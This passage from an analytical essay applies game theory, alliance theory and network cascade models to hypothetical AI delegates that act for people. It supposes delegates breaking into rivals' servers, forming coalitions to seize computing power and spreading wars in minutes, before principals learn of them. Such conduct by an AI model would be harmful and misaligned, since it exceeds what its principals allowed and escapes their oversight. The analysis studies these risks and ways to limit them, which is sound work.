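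Below that level, a promise of certain support is not credible, and the defender does best to leave both sides unsure whether it will help. Over part of this range, it supports the protégé half the time. A loyal protégé in the example gets 4 from a war with support, 0 if it resists and then loses its support, and 2 if it gives in at once. An even chance of support makes resistance worth 2 as well, so the protégé no longer has a reason to prefer resisting. But a challenger that would rather fight than back down still makes its demand, and Zagare and Kilgour place Germany in 1914 in this category. The protégé in their model can refuse a demand but can't start a fight, so the result applies better to stubborn allies than to one that strikes first, as A did.

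Allies can also restrain each other by threatening to withhold support. Hwang, in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, argues that restraint is strongest when a major power holds back a weaker ally. The weaker state often depends on the major power for money as well as protection, and would struggle to find a replacement. Among equals, the ally under pressure can retaliate, and the one applying the pressure may need the alliance just as much. Restraint should therefore be weakest among equal allies that think attack is easy, which is also where chain-ganging is most likely.

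C could still break its promise. Rubin argues that a state may be justified in breaking a defence pledge if it reasonably believes that its ally is about to entrap it and it can't reduce the danger. This justification doesn't help C much if C needs A to survive.

### Fast attacks and good backups

Christensen and Snyder wrote about European armies, so applying their table to AI delegates is an inference. If a break-in takes seconds and can destroy a delegate permanently, the table predicts chain-ganging. A, C and D would want unconditional promises, because an ally that waited for evidence would arrive too late. They might well automate their promises, and then nobody would have time to talk A out of a war.

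Very fast attacks could have the opposite effect. If B can destroy A before C can respond, p and q are both close to 100%, and C gains almost nothing by trying to save A. C might still attack B to avoid being attacked next, but that would be preemption rather than chain-ganging. The pull between allies should be strongest when an attack is fast enough to make delay dangerous but slow enough for help to matter.

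If delegates keep backups in several places and can recover within minutes, they should pass the buck, according to the table. C would expect A to recover without help and would leave somebody else to deal with B. Krier's flash coalitions would make buck-passing more tempting because they form so quickly. In Glenn Snyder's account, states had to ally in peacetime because they would have no time to do so once a war began, but delegates that can form a coalition in a second have little need to prepare for an attack that takes an hour.

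This isn't necessarily dangerous if attackers also think that defence is strong, as Germany did in the 1880s. But a coalition that has secretly found a flaw in widely used software will expect easy victories while everyone else trusts their backups. Backups also don't stop a coalition from stealing data or computing power a little at a time, so B could keep getting stronger without permanently destroying anyone.

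Delegates are also less likely to join an ally's war when they have many allies. A delegate with a million equal allies loses about a millionth of its side's strength when one of them falls, and its own help barely changes that ally's chances. Strict chain-ganging is therefore more plausible within small groups, or between large coalitions that need each other, than among individual members of a huge coalition. Allies with access to each other's systems are an exception. If B can get C's passwords by breaking into A, A's fall endangers C however many other allies C has.

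Delegates might also find it harder to restrain one another by being vague about whether they would fight. If A and C run the same model, A may be able to predict C's decision by working out what it would do in C's place. C could restore the uncertainty by deciding at random, though B would have to believe that C might fight. Threats to leave an alliance would be easy to believe, since a delegate could switch partners in seconds. But in Zagare and Kilgour's game, the defender backs its protégé only because it would rather fight than lose it, so these threats would have little force against an ally that could find a replacement just as quickly.

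### What would replace geography

Any delegate on a network might be able to reach any other, so Europe's checkerboard has no obvious equivalent there. Christensen and Snyder expected their predictions about who would ally with whom to become less useful as sea power, air power and nuclear weapons extended states' reach.

Rivalries between principals could partly take the place of geography. If A's owner and a third party compete with B's owner in different markets, they have a reason to cooperate. These rivalries could change from one issue to the next, unlike borders.

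Shared hardware or software would create another kind of closeness between delegates. If two delegates run in the same data centre or have the same security flaw, an attack on one makes it easier to attack the other. They would therefore have good reason to defend each other, whereas neighbouring states in Europe tended to be enemies.

The biggest difference may be in how allies help. C can lend A computing power, store A's backups or send it a software fix without attacking B. On a checkerboard, helping an ally often meant taking the offensive, which is one reason that faith in defence led to buck-passing. Buck-passing may therefore be less common among delegates than the table suggests. In the earlier example with strong defence, C lost 20 by joining a war that saved it from losing only 5. Helping A would be worthwhile if C could provide the same protection with spare computing power and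 lose only 2.

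## What game theory proves about balances of power and alliance networks

Waltz, Christensen and Snyder reasoned from history and from plausible claims about how leaders think. In the 1980s a few political scientists began to state exactly what the members of an anarchic order want and can do, and to prove whether a balance of power would then protect them. These proofs are more precise than Waltz's argument, but they apply only to orders that meet their assumptions, and an order of AI delegates fits some of those assumptions poorly.

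### Why an attack can stop at half

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, treated international politics as a game in which states see one another's moves and nobody enforces agreements. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a closely related theory over the next few years. Its simplest version makes five assumptions:

- Each state holds some amount of a single resource, which is both its wealth and its military strength.
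- The strengths of allies add up.
- A side with more than half of the total can take everything from the other side, while two sides with exactly half each are deadlocked.
- Every state knows what the others hold, and fighting destroys nothing.
- A state wants above all to survive, and after that to hold as much as possible.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's *The Balance of Power* (1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability. An order has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if states' shares of resources can change only through uneven economic growth, not by one state taking them from another.

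Suppose X holds 120, Y holds 100 and Z holds 80. The total is 300, so any two of them can defeat the third. X and Z agree to attack Y and divide what it has. Y can't beat them, but it can give 30 to X, which brings X to exactly 150.

X now holds half of everything and can't beat Y and Z together, so it needs Z's help to take any more. Z will refuse, because one more unit would give X a majority, and X could then eliminate Z. X wouldn't help Z take everything from Y either, since X would gain nothing. The attack therefore stops, and Y keeps 70 instead of losing everything.

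Y pays X and not Z because X is closer to half. It would take 70 to bring Z up to 150. The same calculation gives the cheapest way out for whichever state the other two attack:

| Attackers | Victim | Cheapest transfer | X, Y and Z afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and Z | Y | 30 to X | 150, 70, 80 |
| X and Y | Z | 30 to X | 150, 100, 50 |
| Y and Z | X | 50 to Y | 70, 150, 80 |

X is the strongest of the three and would have to give up the most. All three survive in every case, so the order has system stability from the start. It has resource stability only after one of them holds exactly half of the resources.

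Wagner's original game did not allow gifts, but Y could put all its strength into resisting Z and leave X free to seize its resources. As X approached half of all resources, Z had to change sides and help Y. How much Y had left depended on how fast X could absorb resources and how long Z took to redirect its forces. Robert Powell and Niou each pointed out to Wagner that Y would lose less by making a gift. Wagner replied that a gift works only if Z has no chance to respond before Y completes it. Otherwise Z can make Y a better offer, and the two will prefer to join forces against X.

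Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. Motin's version of this argument assumes that the three states are roughly equal, but Wagner found that the more stable of the peaceful distributions were unequal, such as 150, 70 and 80.

Wagner also concluded that an order may become less stable if states get better at making binding agreements. Y survives only because Z can't trust X. If X and Z could sign an enforceable contract to take 50 each from Y and then leave each other alone, they would end up with 170 and 130, and Y would be gone. Wagner suggests that Germany may have benefited from this kind of distrust after its defeat in 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union quarreled over how to divide it.

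Delegates might be better than governments at binding themselves to agreements. Two of them could put assets in an automatic escrow that pays out if either cheats, or let each other inspect their code. Obadia's agents, which negotiate and verify on people's behalf, could use the same skills to agree on how to divide up a victim.

### Which actors the balance protects

An actor is essential if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. Niou and Ordeshook proved that, under their assumptions, an order has system stability if and only if every member is essential. X, Y and Z are all essential because each can give either of the others a majority.

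Now suppose four actors have shares of 40, 30, 29 and 1. Any two of the three larger actors hold a majority, so the one with 29 is as useful a partner as the one with 40. The smallest actor never decides which coalition wins, because it and any one of the others together have less than half. The larger three could divide its resources among themselves without upsetting the balance between them, so none of them has to defend it. It can't save itself by giving its resources away either, because all of them would bring the largest actor only to 41.

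A small actor can sometimes survive. If the shares were 50, 30, 19 and 1, the smallest actor would be essential, because its single point would give the largest a majority. The actors with 30 and 19 would then have to protect it for their own sake. A weak actor's safety therefore depends on how strength is divided among the stronger actors, which it can't control.

With eight billion equal delegates, every delegate is formally essential, since a coalition of exactly four billion needs one more member for a majority. But this protects each delegate very little. If the others each chose one of two sides by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the last delegate would decide the outcome would be about 1 in 112,000. If the coin favoured one side by 51 to 49, the chance would be practically zero.

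A few large blocs would make things worse for everyone outside them. Suppose three blocs held 40%, 30% and 29% of all delegates. The remaining 1%, or 80 million delegates, would not be essential even if they all acted together. A weak delegate could join a bloc, but the other members could do without it just as easily, so it would depend on their goodwill or their rules.

### How an alliance holds without an enforcer

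In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) asked when states could all keep their independence with nobody to enforce their agreements. Under these conditions, an alliance lasts only if honoring it is each member's best choice at every stage, given how the others will respond.

Y and Z form this kind of alliance once X holds 150. Together they have just enough to match X. If Z didn't help, X would take Y's 70 and then destroy Z, so Z defends Y whether or not they have a treaty. By contrast, the alliance between X and Z against Y ended as soon as it threatened to make one partner strong enough to eliminate the other.

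In their working paper *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook concluded that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The result refutes the claim that an order without a ruler must collapse, but it doesn't show how often such orders survive.

States could also try collective security, in which they all promise to punish any attacker. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) describes a later result by Niou and Ordeshook that this arrangement can sustain itself, but only weakly. A state tempted to join an attack has to refuse, and every state has to believe that all the others will punish an attacker. Jackson and Nei note that several small conflicts since the Second World War drew no global response, which gives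 states reason to doubt that the others would act.

Both arrangements weaken as the number of agents grows. Z stays loyal to Y because deserting would lead to Z's own destruction. In a coalition of a billion equals, one desertion makes almost no difference, so the coalition would need another way to keep its members loyal, such as controlling their backups or shared computing power.

### Why alliance networks keep shifting

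In Niou and Ordeshook's model, states could join any coalition at any time. The economists Jackson and Nei instead assumed that countries can coordinate only through existing alliances, and asked which networks of alliances would last. They thought a network described the real world better than a division into camps, since the United States, for example, is allied with both Pakistan and India. Among 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries, they found none in which each side consisted of three or more countries that were all allied with one another.

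In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies. The victim's own allies defend it, except for those that have joined the attack. A country is vulnerable if some group of attackers satisfies

strength of attackers > γ × strength of defenders

where γ is greater than 1 if defence has the advantage and less than 1 if attack does. Jackson and Nei call a network "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

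- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could make another country vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is necessary, in the sense that either partner would become vulnerable without it.

The last condition follows from the assumption that maintaining an alliance is always at least a small burden, so countries drop the ones they don't need.

With three or more countries, no network that contains any alliances can meet all of these conditions. To see why, suppose that delegates A, B, C and E each have a strength of 1, and that γ is also 1. A is allied only with C, and B only with E. B and E can't defeat A, because two attackers would face two defenders. A needs C, since it would lose to B and E alone. But B can offer C an alliance and a share of the spoils, and if C accepts, A faces three attackers with no help.

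The general proof works the same way. If a country needs an ally, some group of attackers would defeat it if that ally were gone. The ally can't already be allied with the group's leader, because then it could join the attack and the country would be vulnerable from the start. So the leader and the ally can form a new alliance, and their attack will succeed. A country can avoid this by having so many allies that it could lose any one of them and still be safe, but then it has no military reason to maintain them all.

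The theorem holds for any distribution of strength and any value of γ, even if γ differs from one war to another. A world with no alliances is stable only if defence is so strong that the weakest country could hold off the two strongest.

Jackson and Nei also tested stricter rules about who can fight together. If only the defenders must all be allied with one another, the result is the same. If only the attackers must all be allied with one another, and all countries are equally strong, stable networks can exist when there are enough countries and attack has the advantage. The danger of attack gives each country a reason to keep many allies. If those allies belong to several separate groups, no single group is strong enough to defeat the country and its remaining allies.

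The theorem means that without a stable network, some country will always have a reason to change its alliances or to attack. It doesn't imply constant war, because the model doesn't cover how quickly countries act on that reason.

### How trade can hold a network together

Jackson and Nei then let allies trade with one another. Trade gives a country a reason to keep allies it doesn't need for defence, and it makes attacking a trading partner more expensive. Each effect can make a network stable.

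To show this, they assume that all countries are alike. A country gains f(d) from having d partners, with each new partner adding less than the one before, and loses c for each partner. They also assume that every country has d* partners, the number that maximizes f(d) − cd.

In one kind of stable network, no two countries share more than a few allies. If they share at most k, the network is stable, however rich the spoils of war, as long as

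γ ≥ (d* + 1)/(d* − k − 1)

Suppose each country has ten partners and any two countries have at most two partners in common. In the worst case, one of the victim's partners attacks it with the attacker's nine other partners and a new recruit, for a total of 11 attackers. Up to four of them could be former defenders of the victim. The 11 attackers would then face seven defenders, the victim and its six remaining allies, so the victim is safe if defence has an advantage of at least 11/7, or about 1.57.

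The other kind of network relies on partners being too valuable to attack. Two attackers would each get half of the spoils and lose the victim as a trading partner. If half of the spoils is worth no more than a country's last partner adds to its income, nobody attacks a partner. The network is then stable if γ is at least (d* + 1)/(d* − 1), which is 11/9, or about 1.22, for countries with ten partners. Allies can form tight groups in this kind of network, as many do today.

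### Trade or nuclear weapons?

Jackson and Nei think that the growth of trade explains much of the peace since the Second World War. Their figures show a large change in both alliances and wars:

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (1950–2003) |
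| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

Wars per pair of countries fell more than tenfold, partly because the number of countries rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, adding thousands of pairs of distant countries that were never likely to fight. Wars per country fell about threefold, which is probably the better guide. The count of alliances also includes treaties that promise only consultation, so the later network contains fewer defence pledges than it appears to.

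Nuclear weapons are an obvious rival explanation. Jackson and Nei answer that their theorem already covers them, because it holds for any distribution of strength and any advantage to defence. If every country had nuclear weapons, their model would predict a stable world with no alliances. But few countries have them, and most countries have many allies.

This is a good argument that nuclear weapons alone don't explain why alliances became so dense and lasting, but a much weaker argument about war. Fear of nuclear retaliation could have kept the great powers from fighting even in a network that doesn't meet Jackson and Nei's definition of stability, since one alliance that a country could do without is enough to make a network unstable under that definition.

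The timing doesn't fit trade especially well either. In the figures that Jackson and Nei reproduce, exports were 11.9% of world output in 1913 and 11.7% in 1973. They suggest that trade before 1914 was not yet interlocked enough to prevent the First World War. Moving the dividing line from 1960 back to 1950 also barely changes the averages for wars, even though exports in 1950 were only 7.1% of output, less than in 1880.

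More detailed evidence gives some support to the idea that trade reduces war. Jackson and Nei looked at countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other between 1950 and 2000, and found that pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. Because war also disrupts trade, they repeated the analysis with only the first year of each war. More trade was still associated with a lower chance of war, but the association was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the dependence between observations of the same pair in different years.

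Jackson and Nei also found that each additional trading partner was associated with about 8% lower odds of being at war. That estimate was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when they controlled for lasting differences between countries. They acknowledge that the historical trends don't establish causation, since incomes, technology and the number of democracies changed in the same decades.

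### Do delegates fit the assumptions?

In *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1994) observed that some scholars thought war was least likely when power was equal, some when it was unequal, and some that the distribution of power made no difference. He argued that each view follows from some plausible set of premises. Which view applies to delegates therefore depends on which premises hold for them.

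Adding up strengths is reasonable for armies, but two delegates with the same break-in tool may be no stronger than one. A delegate with 1% of the world's computing power might defeat all the others if it knew of a secret flaw in software that everybody used. Holding exactly half of the computing power would then protect nobody, and the arguments of Wagner and of Niou and Ordeshook would fail. Jackson and Nei need only the weaker assumption that a larger group is at least as strong as a smaller one. Even that assumption can be false for delegates that have access to each other's systems, because a careless new ally gives attackers another way in.

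The gift that saved Y also requires Y to know exactly how much computing power X has. Suppose X had secretly rented more and held 126, 5% more than Y believed. After Y's gift of 30, X would have 156 out of 306, which is a majority, and could eliminate both others. A delegate can hide computing power, or rent more at short notice, much more easily than a state can hide an army. A delegate might also transfer resources in seconds, before a rival could make a counter-offer, but the rival could be just as fast.

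War that does little harm to those fighting it is more worrying when there are more than two parties. If two well-informed states can keep their promises and war does them any harm at all, there is always some deal that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, showed that three such states do not always have a deal they all prefer, and can end up at war.

A simple calculation shows how the difficulty can arise. Three equal delegates dispute a prize of 100, any two can defeat the third, and a war destroys an amount w of the prize. No pair has a reason to attack only if every pair already gets at least 100 − w between them. Each delegate belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to 200. Peace therefore requires

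3(100 − w) ≤ 200

so w has to be at least 33. For a very large number of equal delegates, any majority of which could seize the prize, a war would have to destroy about half of it. Break-ins might destroy far less, because stolen data and captured machines still work.

This calculation assumes that the winners can trust each other to share the prize as agreed. If they can't, their distrust could protect the victim, as distrust protected Y. Delegates that rent their computing power might also be poor targets, since the owner of the machines could cancel the lease after an attack. But the owner would then be acting as something like an enforcer.

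The instability Jackson and Nei found depends on links taking enough resources to maintain that countries drop the ones they don't need. A link between two delegates might take almost none, so they would have little reason to drop it. That would make alliances more stable, but a network in which everyone is allied would still be unstable, because any delegate could lead all the others against a single victim.

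The overlap between delegates' allies matters more. If each delegate had 150 allies and no two delegates shared more than 20, Jackson and Nei's formula would require a defensive advantage of 151/129, or about 1.17. If pairs shared up to 100, it would require 151/49, or about 3.1. People who work together or live in the same town know many of the same people, so their delegates would probably have many allies in common.

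Flash coalitions like Krier's are a bigger problem for these networks. Jackson and Nei consider new alliances one at a time in their stability conditions, and they note that letting groups of countries ally all at once can only reduce the number of war-stable networks. If an attacker in the first of these examples could recruit 1,000 strangers at once, about 1,150 attackers would face 130 defenders, so defence would need an advantage of nearly nine to one.

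### Could delegates rely on trade?

Delegates would have plenty to trade, including computing power, data and whatever their principals buy and sell. Trade would give them a reason to keep many links, as it does for countries in Jackson and Nei's model. But trade may not stop them from attacking their partners, because a delegate could replace most partners easily.

Suppose that a delegate gains 20√d from having d partners and loses 1 for each of them. It does best with 100 partners, for a net gain of 100, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0025. Two delegates would therefore profit from attacking a shared partner if the spoils were worth more than about 0.005. Trade could be a real restraint only between delegates that can't easily replace each other, such as one that stores the other's backups or has adapted its software to the other's over several years.

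Other delegates could discourage betrayal by refusing to deal with anyone who attacks a partner. An attacker in the example would lose its entire gain of 100 if all its partners did this. The boycott would be easier to keep up than a war of punishment, because each partner would give up only 0.0025 by joining. But the partners would have to know who was behind the attack, and a delegate that can copy itself could come back under another name.

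## How a war could spread among billions of allied delegates

When A breaks into B's servers, C and D have to decide whether to fight. If they do, their own allies face the same decision, and so on. Epidemiologists summarise this kind of spread with a reproduction number, R, which for a war is the average number of new participants each participant brings in. Nobody has measured R for AI delegates, so the numbers below are illustrative, but they show which quantities matter most.

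### A simple model

Suppose each participant has k allies that are not yet in the war, and each of them joins with probability q. Then

R = kq

With 150 such allies and a 0.6% chance that each one joins, R is 0.9. A brings in 0.9 allies on average, those bring in another 0.81, and so on. Counting A, the average war has

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

participants, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9.

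If R is above 1, each round of joining is larger on average than the last, and the sum has no limit. Some wars still end early because, by luck, none of the first few allies joins. A war dies out only if every ally that joins starts a chain that dies out. Let s be the chance that a war keeps growing. If the number of joiners follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many independent events are each unlikely, then

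1 − s = e^(−Rs)

Even these wars eventually run out of delegates to recruit. If alliances connected delegates at random, such a war would draw in a share of them roughly equal to s, which is about 18% for an R of 1.1 and 58% for an R of 1.5. Out of eight billion delegates, that is 1.4 billion and 4.7 billion respectively.

If each of eight billion delegates had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of striking first, there would be about eight first strikes a day, even though any single delegate would strike first only about once in 2.7 million years. In this table, a "giant war" is one that keeps growing until it runs out of recruits.

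| R | Average participants | Chance that a war becomes giant | With 8 first strikes a day | With 8 first strikes in 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | None | 16 participants a day | 16 participants in 1,000 days |
| 0.9 | 10 | None | 80 participants a day | 80 participants in 1,000 days |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% | A giant war within about 17 hours | A giant war within about 2 years |
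| 1.5 | No limit | 58% | A giant war within about 5 hours | A giant war within about 7 months |

The times in the last two columns are averages. If R is 1.1, making first strikes a thousand times rarer delays a war among more than a billion delegates by only about two years. Reducing R to 0.9 prevents that war, even with eight strikes a day.

Small changes in R also matter a great deal just below 1. If R is 0.9, about one war in 100,000 reaches 1,000 participants, so eight strikes a day would produce a war of that size about once in 35 years. If R is exactly 1, about 2.5% of wars get that large, and the same eight strikes a day would produce one every five days.

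Wars between states vary in size in a similar way. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fitted a curve to the battle deaths in the 51 largest wars from 1823 to 2003, and found that the probability of a war of size x falls roughly as x to the power −1.53. In the branching model, the exponent is −1.5 when R is 1. The match may be a coincidence, since the data count deaths instead of participants and many other processes produce similar curves. The paper also found that the dates when wars began fit a constant random rate, as the model assumes for first strikes.

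Distance also helps keep states out of wars, but delegates would mostly lack this protection because they could usually reach the enemy over the network. Siverson and Starr, in *A study of wars and what causes them to expand*, explained the spread of wars between 1816 and 1965 by states' opportunity to join, which depends on geographical proximity, and their willingness, which depends partly on alliances.

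### Overlapping alliances and unequal allies

Delegates' allies would often overlap, so many of a newcomer's allies would already be fighting. In the simple model, though, every newcomer has a fresh set of allies. If 1,000 delegates are all allied with one another and nobody else, their side of a war can't grow beyond 1,000, even if R is very large.

A few outside links are enough to undo this protection. Suppose each of the 1,000 has one ally in another group of the same size, and that ally has only a one in 500 chance of joining the war but brings in its whole group if it does. Each group at war will then bring in two more on average, so R for groups is 2, even though any single outside link would almost never spread the war.

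B has allies too, so A's strike may start a chain on each side. The chance that at least one chain keeps growing then rises from 18% to 32% if R is 1.1, and from 58% to 83% if R is 1.5. Newcomers may also attack delegates that were not yet in the war. If each newcomer brings in 0.8 allies and attacks 0.3 new victims on average, R is 1.1, which is enough for a giant war even though neither number would be enough alone. *Decomposing Network Influence* (2017) found similar behavior among countries, which tend to start more conflict with those their allies were fighting in the previous period.

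Some delegates will be allied with both sides and may stay out. If a fifth of the potential joiners stay out, an R of 1.1 falls to 0.88. Some evidence suggests that indirect ties also discourage wars from starting. *Peace dividends of military alliances go farther than you'd think*, published in The Conversation, reports that states are more likely to have peaceful relations with the allies of their allies, and even with the allies of those allies.

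But a war can create new alliances. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of research on networks of friends and enemies, warns that the rule "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" can provoke war when actors apply it mechanically, because it builds coalitions against a common target. A delegate could find thousands of its enemy's enemies in seconds, so k might grow during the war.

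The average number of allies can also be misleading when some delegates have many more than others. Suppose 99% of delegates have 10 allies, 1% have 1,000, and each ally has a 5% chance of joining. The average delegate has about 20 allies, which suggests that R is about 1. But a randomly chosen alliance is 100 times as likely to include a given delegate with 1,000 allies as a given delegate with 10. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) uses a formula for R that accounts for this, and here it gives about 25. If the 1% with the most allies refused to join any war, R would be about 0.2.

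Strong delegates make attractive allies, so they would probably have the most alliances. They could therefore contain a war by staying out of it. A delegate strong enough to end the fighting at once might also contain it by joining, though its opponents' allies might see this as a reason to join too.

### Do more allies make a large war more likely?

So far q has been the same however many allies a delegate has. In Duncan Watts's threshold model, which researchers use to study cascades such as power failures and fashions, a member of a network instead joins once the fraction of its neighbours that have joined reaches some threshold. A delegate with a threshold of 10% would follow a single ally to war if it had five allies, but not if it had 50.

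*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that if all delegates have the same threshold φ, a single first strike can set off a very large cascade only when they have between 1 and 1/φ allies on average. For a threshold of 10%, that is between one and ten allies. With fewer allies, the network is too fragmented, and with more, one ally at war is too small a share of a delegate's allies to draw it in. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that clustering, where a delegate's allies are also allied with each other, makes cascades smaller when alliances are very few or very many, but larger in between. One reason may be that a hesitant delegate in a close group hears from several fighting allies at once.

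Thresholds would vary among real delegates. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that when thresholds vary, whether extra links encourage or suppress large cascades depends on how many members have thresholds close to zero. The next table applies their reasoning to three cases. In each case, a delegate with ten allies has a 20% chance of joining when one ally goes to war, and each delegate that joins can draw in any of its allies except the one that drew it in.

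| How the chance of joining falls as the number of allies k grows | R with 10 allies | R with 150 allies | R with 1,000 allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to 1/√k (many very low thresholds) | 1.8 | 7.7 | 20 |
| In proportion to 1/k | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to 1/k² (few very low thresholds) | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A delegate that fights only because an ally's defeat would weaken its own side probably belongs in the middle row. With twice as many equal allies, losing one matters about half as much, so the two effects roughly cancel. Automatic pledges would be worse than any of these cases, because q would not fall as k rose, and R would grow in proportion to k. An R above 1 makes a giant war possible, but as Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal stress, it does not determine how likely such a cascade is or how large it will be.

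Allies can also deter first strikes. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* argues that a potential attacker can learn from alliances who is likely to intervene, and that different kinds of pledges convey different information. If q is fixed, first strikes must become much rarer to make up for a larger k. If doubling the number of allies raises R from 0.4 to 0.8, the average war becomes three times as large, so first strikes must fall by two thirds to keep the number of participants the same.

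If adding allies raises R from 0.6 to 1.2, the trade-off between fewer first strikes and larger wars is much worse. At an R of 0.6, eight first strikes a day draw in about 20 delegates a day and never cause a giant war. At an R of 1.2, even if the extra allies deterred 99 out of 100 strikes, a giant war would still start after about 40 days on average.

### When both sides claim to be the victim

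A struck first, so C's defensive pledge should not apply. If all A's allies had made such pledges and kept strictly to them, A would fight alone. B's allies would have to help B, but the war could stop there if their own allies had promised to help only the victims of an unprovoked attack. If 1.2 of B's allies joined on average, the average war would have 3.2 participants, including A and B. If every newcomer could also call on its own allies, and 1.2 of them joined on average, the war could grow to billions of participants.

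This protection works only if the allies agree on who began the war. A will argue that B's probing was the first attack, and once B hits back, A can show its allies evidence of a real break-in. Allies on both sides may then conclude that their pledges apply. Suppose R would be 1.2 if every ally believed its partner. R then falls below 1 only if more than a sixth of the allies that would otherwise join reject their partner's story.

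Hammond and colleagues propose tools for building trust between AI agents, including unique identifiers, monitoring that preserves privacy, and ways for agents to inspect or simulate one another. These tools may help with a disputed first strike, though this is an inference, and they seem likely to help with some disputes more than others.

C could tell whose break-in came first from a log that neither A nor B can alter, perhaps one that the data centre's owner keeps. The log would be less useful if B had attacked from a third delegate's hijacked machines, because it might then point to the wrong attacker. It would also do little to settle the main dispute between A and B, because A admits that it broke in first but insists that B was about to do the same. A log can show that B rented computing power and probed A's servers, but not what B would have done that night. B's instructions and code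 would be better evidence, though sharing them might reveal its principal's secrets. Cryptographic methods might let B prove a particular fact without revealing the rest.

C could also make its pledge verifiable by writing it as code that sends help only if an agreed log records that someone other than A struck first. A could read the code in advance and know it would fight alone if it attacked first. This might restrain A better than a treaty with a vague exception for provocation.

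False alarms would trigger automatic pledges too. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a whole network. If eight billion delegates each had an attack detector that gave one false alarm every million days, they would get 8,000 false alarms a day, a thousand times the number of real first strikes in the earlier example. Requiring a second, independent detector to confirm each attack would help, but two copies of the same software would probably make many of the same mistakes.

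### Restraint at machine speed

If R is 1.5 and a war does not die out early, about 50 rounds of joining would bring in more than a billion delegates. At one second per round, this would take less than a minute, and most principals would learn of the war only when it was enormous. If every ally waited an hour before joining, the same spread would take about two days.

Waiting helps only if allies learn something that makes them less willing to fight, which lowers R, or if A and B settle in the meantime. Someone also has to use the time well. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

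Financial markets have more experience with deliberate pauses. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Exchanges halted trading, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses between AI systems. An exchange can halt trading because trades go through it. Delegates under anarchy have no central institution that can stop them, so they would have to write delays into their pledges and trust one another to wait.

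A would be reluctant to accept a delay if B could destroy it in seconds. The allies could reduce this problem by delaying only retaliation. C could help A defend and repair itself immediately, but wait an hour for evidence before attacking B. This would work well against break-ins that A can recover from, but poorly against data theft.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Rules that make allies slower to fight may also make it easier for everyone to leave a threat for someone else to deal with. For example, B's group might be taking over unaligned delegates through a flaw in widely used software, and any one of N delegates could stop it by finding and publishing a fix. That delegate would lose c by doing the work, and everyone would gain b, which is larger than c. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, where everyone gains if one person acts but each would prefer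 someone else to do it.

One solution is for exactly one delegate to act, but the delegates may have no way to decide which. If they are all alike and decide separately, each will act with some probability p. They are willing to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same. Acting is worth b − c. Waiting is worth b unless all the others wait too, so

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

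and therefore (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The next table shows the results if acting costs a tenth of the benefit.

| Number of delegates | Chance that a given delegate acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| 8 billion | About 1 in 3.5 billion | 10% |

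Adding delegates makes failure more likely, but only up to a limit of c/b, the loss from acting divided by the benefit. In a large group, the size of that loss matters much more than the number of members. If the loss is half the benefit, a very large group fails about half the time.

Experiments with people support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in the wider research.

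*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested volunteering in unusually large groups. Each member received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. Groups of three had a volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, although the theory predicts that a group of about 100 will have none about half the time at the lower cost and about 80% of the time at the higher. The experiment had only one group of about 100 at each cost, but around a fifth of the members in these groups volunteered, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

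Some people apparently want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told participants that one member of their group had missed out on a $10 bonus and another member could give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the helper would be publicly identified. Volunteering early had no advantage except a better chance of being the person who paid. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that enough people have this preference to overcome free-riding, unless the task needs widespread participation.

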